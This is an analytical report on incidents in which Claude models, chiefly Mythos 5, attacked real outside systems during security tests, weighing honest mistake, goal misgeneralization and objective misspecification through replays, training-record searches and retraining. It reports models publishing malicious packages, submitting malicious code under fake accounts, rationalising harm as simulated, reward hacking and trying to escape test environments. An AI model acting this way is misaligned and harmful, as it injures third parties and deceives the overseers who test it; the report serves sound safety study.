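- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
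- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after trying to abandon the task and finding that it could not.

Anthropic studied the first three incidents in depth and was most concerned about Mythos 5. The three main explanations for what that model did lead to different predictions.

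| Explanation | If the model sees clearer evidence that its target is real | What the training rewards favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the model thought everything was simulated | It stops | Nothing relevant |
| Goal misgeneralization: it learned to finish tasks whatever the harm, from rewards that were right | It may carry on | Respecting limits, wherever training tested them |
| Objective misspecification: it learned this from rewards that were wrong | It may carry on | Finishing tasks at the expense of limits |

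Changing the evidence can therefore test for an honest mistake, but it cannot separate the other two explanations.

### The model's own statements

Anthropic at first favoured the explanation that the model had made an honest mistake. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (quoted in Forkast); a harness is the software that runs a test. The main evidence was that Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company withdrew its first explanation and conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements alone.

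Training shapes a model's account of its beliefs, as it does the rest of its behaviour. Anthropic therefore checked whether the account matched the evidence. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1 percent that way. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

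The model could evidently recognise a real system, which counts against a simple lack of ability. But the gap between 79 and 1 percent overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the instructions ruling out internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude that the system is real.

The timing of Mythos 5's answers is harder to reconcile with an honest mistake. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of answers. The figure then fell to about 15 percent and was near zero by the time the package went out. The model had therefore recognised the risk when it chose the plan.

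Its answers also depended on things that had no bearing on the truth. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers, but in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56 percent of cases it went back to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or limited its actions.

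Anthropic also looked for beliefs that the model had not written down, using tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. One tool's output described the environment as real in 19 percent of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called it simulated. These tools can produce unfounded descriptions, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

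### Replays with edited evidence

The investigators use replays to test the honest-mistake explanation without relying on the model's own explanation of its behaviour. They cut a transcript just before a decision, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue many times. They then compare its actions with those in unedited replays. Since only the edited evidence differs, any systematic change in behaviour is an effect of that evidence.

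Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45 percent. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, it should have attacked less often as its doubts grew.

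A defender of the honest-mistake explanation could reply that "might be real" is weaker than "is real". Another replay gives this reply some support. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the model did have a limit, but it applied it only when the evidence left no room for doubt. Continuing despite a substantial chance of harming strangers is reckless, even if the model is unsure whether the target is real.

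Another replay tested whether the model carried on simply because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns followed the reminder.

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

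Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It is consistent with a learned goal of finishing the task, which guides the model's behaviour again once the reminder is no longer the last thing the model has read. It is also consistent with a weakness in following instructions over long tasks, which would be closer to a capability failure.

The same method produced different results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so further proof made little difference. It acted against the company in 69 percent of unedited replays and 67 percent of those with added proof. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Its failure depended on a barely examined belief that it had permission.

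The internal research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from the point where it had first stopped, so the original outcome was partly luck. But when Anthropic offered it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its intended target. An investigator looking for a single cause of all the incidents would have missed these differences.

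In every replay, the model starts from a transcript full of its own earlier misconduct. It may continue the misconduct to stay consistent, so the rates do not measure how often it would have begun misbehaving.

### A second incident and an independent test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026, after deliberately giving the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a volunteer's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not, and the institute found no resulting harm.

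The institute was more cautious than Anthropic from the start. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the institute's first report left open how far the agent had thought it was in a fictional scenario. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's later description of the fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty". How severe the dishonesty was depends partly on whether the model really believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

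Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that question for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary of the work so far. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue with simulated tools. They added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Separately, they asked the model about the same edited situation.

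After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. If the replays are independent, the true rate is above about 89 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays.

Anthropic found the same pattern in a different incident, with a different kind of edit. The institute's version is less clear in one respect, because the edited summary still listed the next steps of the attack alongside the clarifications. The model therefore had both a plan and objections to it, and may have persisted partly because it was following the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on a task normally come from the system or the user, not from a summary.

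Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is common among human programmers. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the researchers infer that the model's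 reasoning was motivated.

One-sided errors can also arise without a motive. Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That assumption should weaken as contrary evidence arrives, but Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. Another model judged that the evidence Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

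Given the institute's findings, an honest mistake alone is unlikely to explain the behaviour, but the findings can't show where training went wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Alignment training may have generalized well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, which sounds more like objective misspecification. They describe their evidence for such causes as indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

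### Biased reasoning in the training records

Anthropic did have that information. It used language models to search the records of reinforcement learning for episodes in which a model recognised a limit, justified breaking it and then broke it. The table shows how common these episodes were at three stages of training.

| Stage | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
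| Early | 3.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Middle | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Late | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the episodes were mild. In the largest group, 42 percent of the total, the model reasoned that the tests would not check whether it had followed an instruction.

A second search looked for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that its environment was simulated, which is closer to what happened in the incident. Such acts appeared in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In the affected task families, the rate fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late in training.

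The rate of biased reasoning did not rise, so Anthropic concludes that training did not obviously reward it. This is some evidence against objective misspecification, because a reward that strongly and consistently favoured the behaviour would normally have made it more common.

But a flat rate doesn't rule out a flawed reward. The overall rate is an average over many kinds of task, so a rise in a few of them may not show up in it. Suppose 1 percent of tasks are flawed in a way that rewards biased reasoning.

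| Tasks | Share of training | Early rate | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| All others | 99% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Overall | 100% | 2% | 2% |

The flawed tasks have taught the model to reason its way around limits, yet the overall rate has not changed. Anthropic partly answered this objection with its second search, which found a falling rate in a suspicious group of tasks. The rate may not have fallen in other flawed tasks.

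A flat or falling rate can also result from opposing pressures. Some faulty rewards may have favoured the behaviour while other rewards discouraged it, so the rate might have fallen further without the faulty ones. A reward audit could check this directly, but Anthropic published the frequency of the episodes, not their rewards. It does report that biased reasoning often accompanied unintended actions where the training environment failed to enforce a limit, so some of those actions may well have earned reward.

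The rate in training also does not predict how severe later behaviour will be. In the computer-use tasks, Opus 5 excused reckless acts slightly more often than Mythos 5 did late in training, at 0.21 percent, but it showed much less biased reasoning in later tests. A reward for something milder, such as persistence or ignoring unenforced rules, could have generalized into the conduct seen in the incident, and a search for the severe behaviour would not find that reward.

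The computer-use tasks also have the conditions for goal misgeneralization. Their websites were simulated, so a model that assumed it was in a simulation was always right, much as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level. Training on these tasks could not distinguish a model that oversteps its limits only in simulations from one that labels its surroundings a simulation whenever that would justify overstepping them. Distinguishing the two would require a real system, which developers cannot safely use for training.

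### Training with more alignment environments

Anthropic's best evidence about causes comes from changing the training. Its alignment environments are tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get round it.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One was trained with early forms of these environments, while the other was trained without them and also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, and now considers removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

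Comparing these two versions cannot show how much the environments mattered, because the versions also differed in the penalty for clarifying questions. That penalty may itself be a cause, since a model that has learned not to ask may be less likely to check whether it has permission. This would be a case of objective misspecification.

In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained a new branch from it with more alignment environments. It compared this branch with the released Mythos 5, which had come from the same copy. Another model graded both branches for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

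| Model | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting copy | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The released model improved by 1.1 points on average and the new branch by 2.4. Adding training about limits reduced the failure, which supports the view that training had left a gap. It does not rule out a faulty reward, because each alignment environment adds both a new situation and a new reward for handling it well, and those rewards could also have counteracted bad lessons from elsewhere. The comparison also measures biased reasoning in simulations, not the attacks themselves.

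Results from later models seem to support the same conclusion, but they have another possible explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated security exercises and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and their data cannot separate them.

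Anthropic's own simulations have a related problem. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs of a simulated security exercise, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had stated that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. This was true, so we can't tell from these runs whether the model reached that conclusion from the evidence or because it was convenient.

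### A model trained to cheat

A further experiment showed that a bad reward can lead a model to attack other systems. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It tested eight production models and a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the task as intended. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs. None of the production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, attacked it in any run.

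The comparison with the ordinary Opus 4.8 is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead a model to attack outsiders, which makes objective misspecification a possible cause of the real incidents. It was the actual cause only if Mythos 5's training also included enough similar rewards and the incident would not have happened without them. The experiment tested neither condition, because it used a different model and deliberately rewarded cheating heavily.

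Mythos 5, the model behind the worst real incident, attacked in none of its simulated runs, like the others. This makes it harder to connect its real misconduct with that of the specially trained version. Either the two had different sources, or the simulation differed too much from the original test to bring out the misconduct in Mythos 5. The simulation's instructions did state that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, and Mythos 5 had responded to clear statements of that kind before.

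Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to break out of their test environments. In a set of ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The company had removed exploitable environments from the training of its newer models, which fits this suspicion. But it had also changed their alignment training, so it is impossible to tell which change was responsible by comparing the generations.

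### How far the attribution gets

The replays make it unlikely that an honest mistake fully explains Mythos 5's behaviour. It is still unclear whether the behaviour is a case of objective misspecification or goal misgeneralization. Under the feedback definition, the answer depends on how the flagged training episodes were scored. Under the causal definition, finding the answer requires retraining from the shared copy with only the flawed tasks corrected, an experiment Anthropic has not reported. Another pair of runs, with and without the penalty for clarifying questions, would test the other suspect reward.

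All the evidence about training comes from Anthropic. In September the company signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October the UK institute was also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

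Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward misconduct, and is also expanding its alignment training, without waiting to learn which fault caused the incidents. Making both repairs is sensible when either fault could be responsible, but if the next model behaves well, researchers will not be able to tell from its behaviour which repair it needed.
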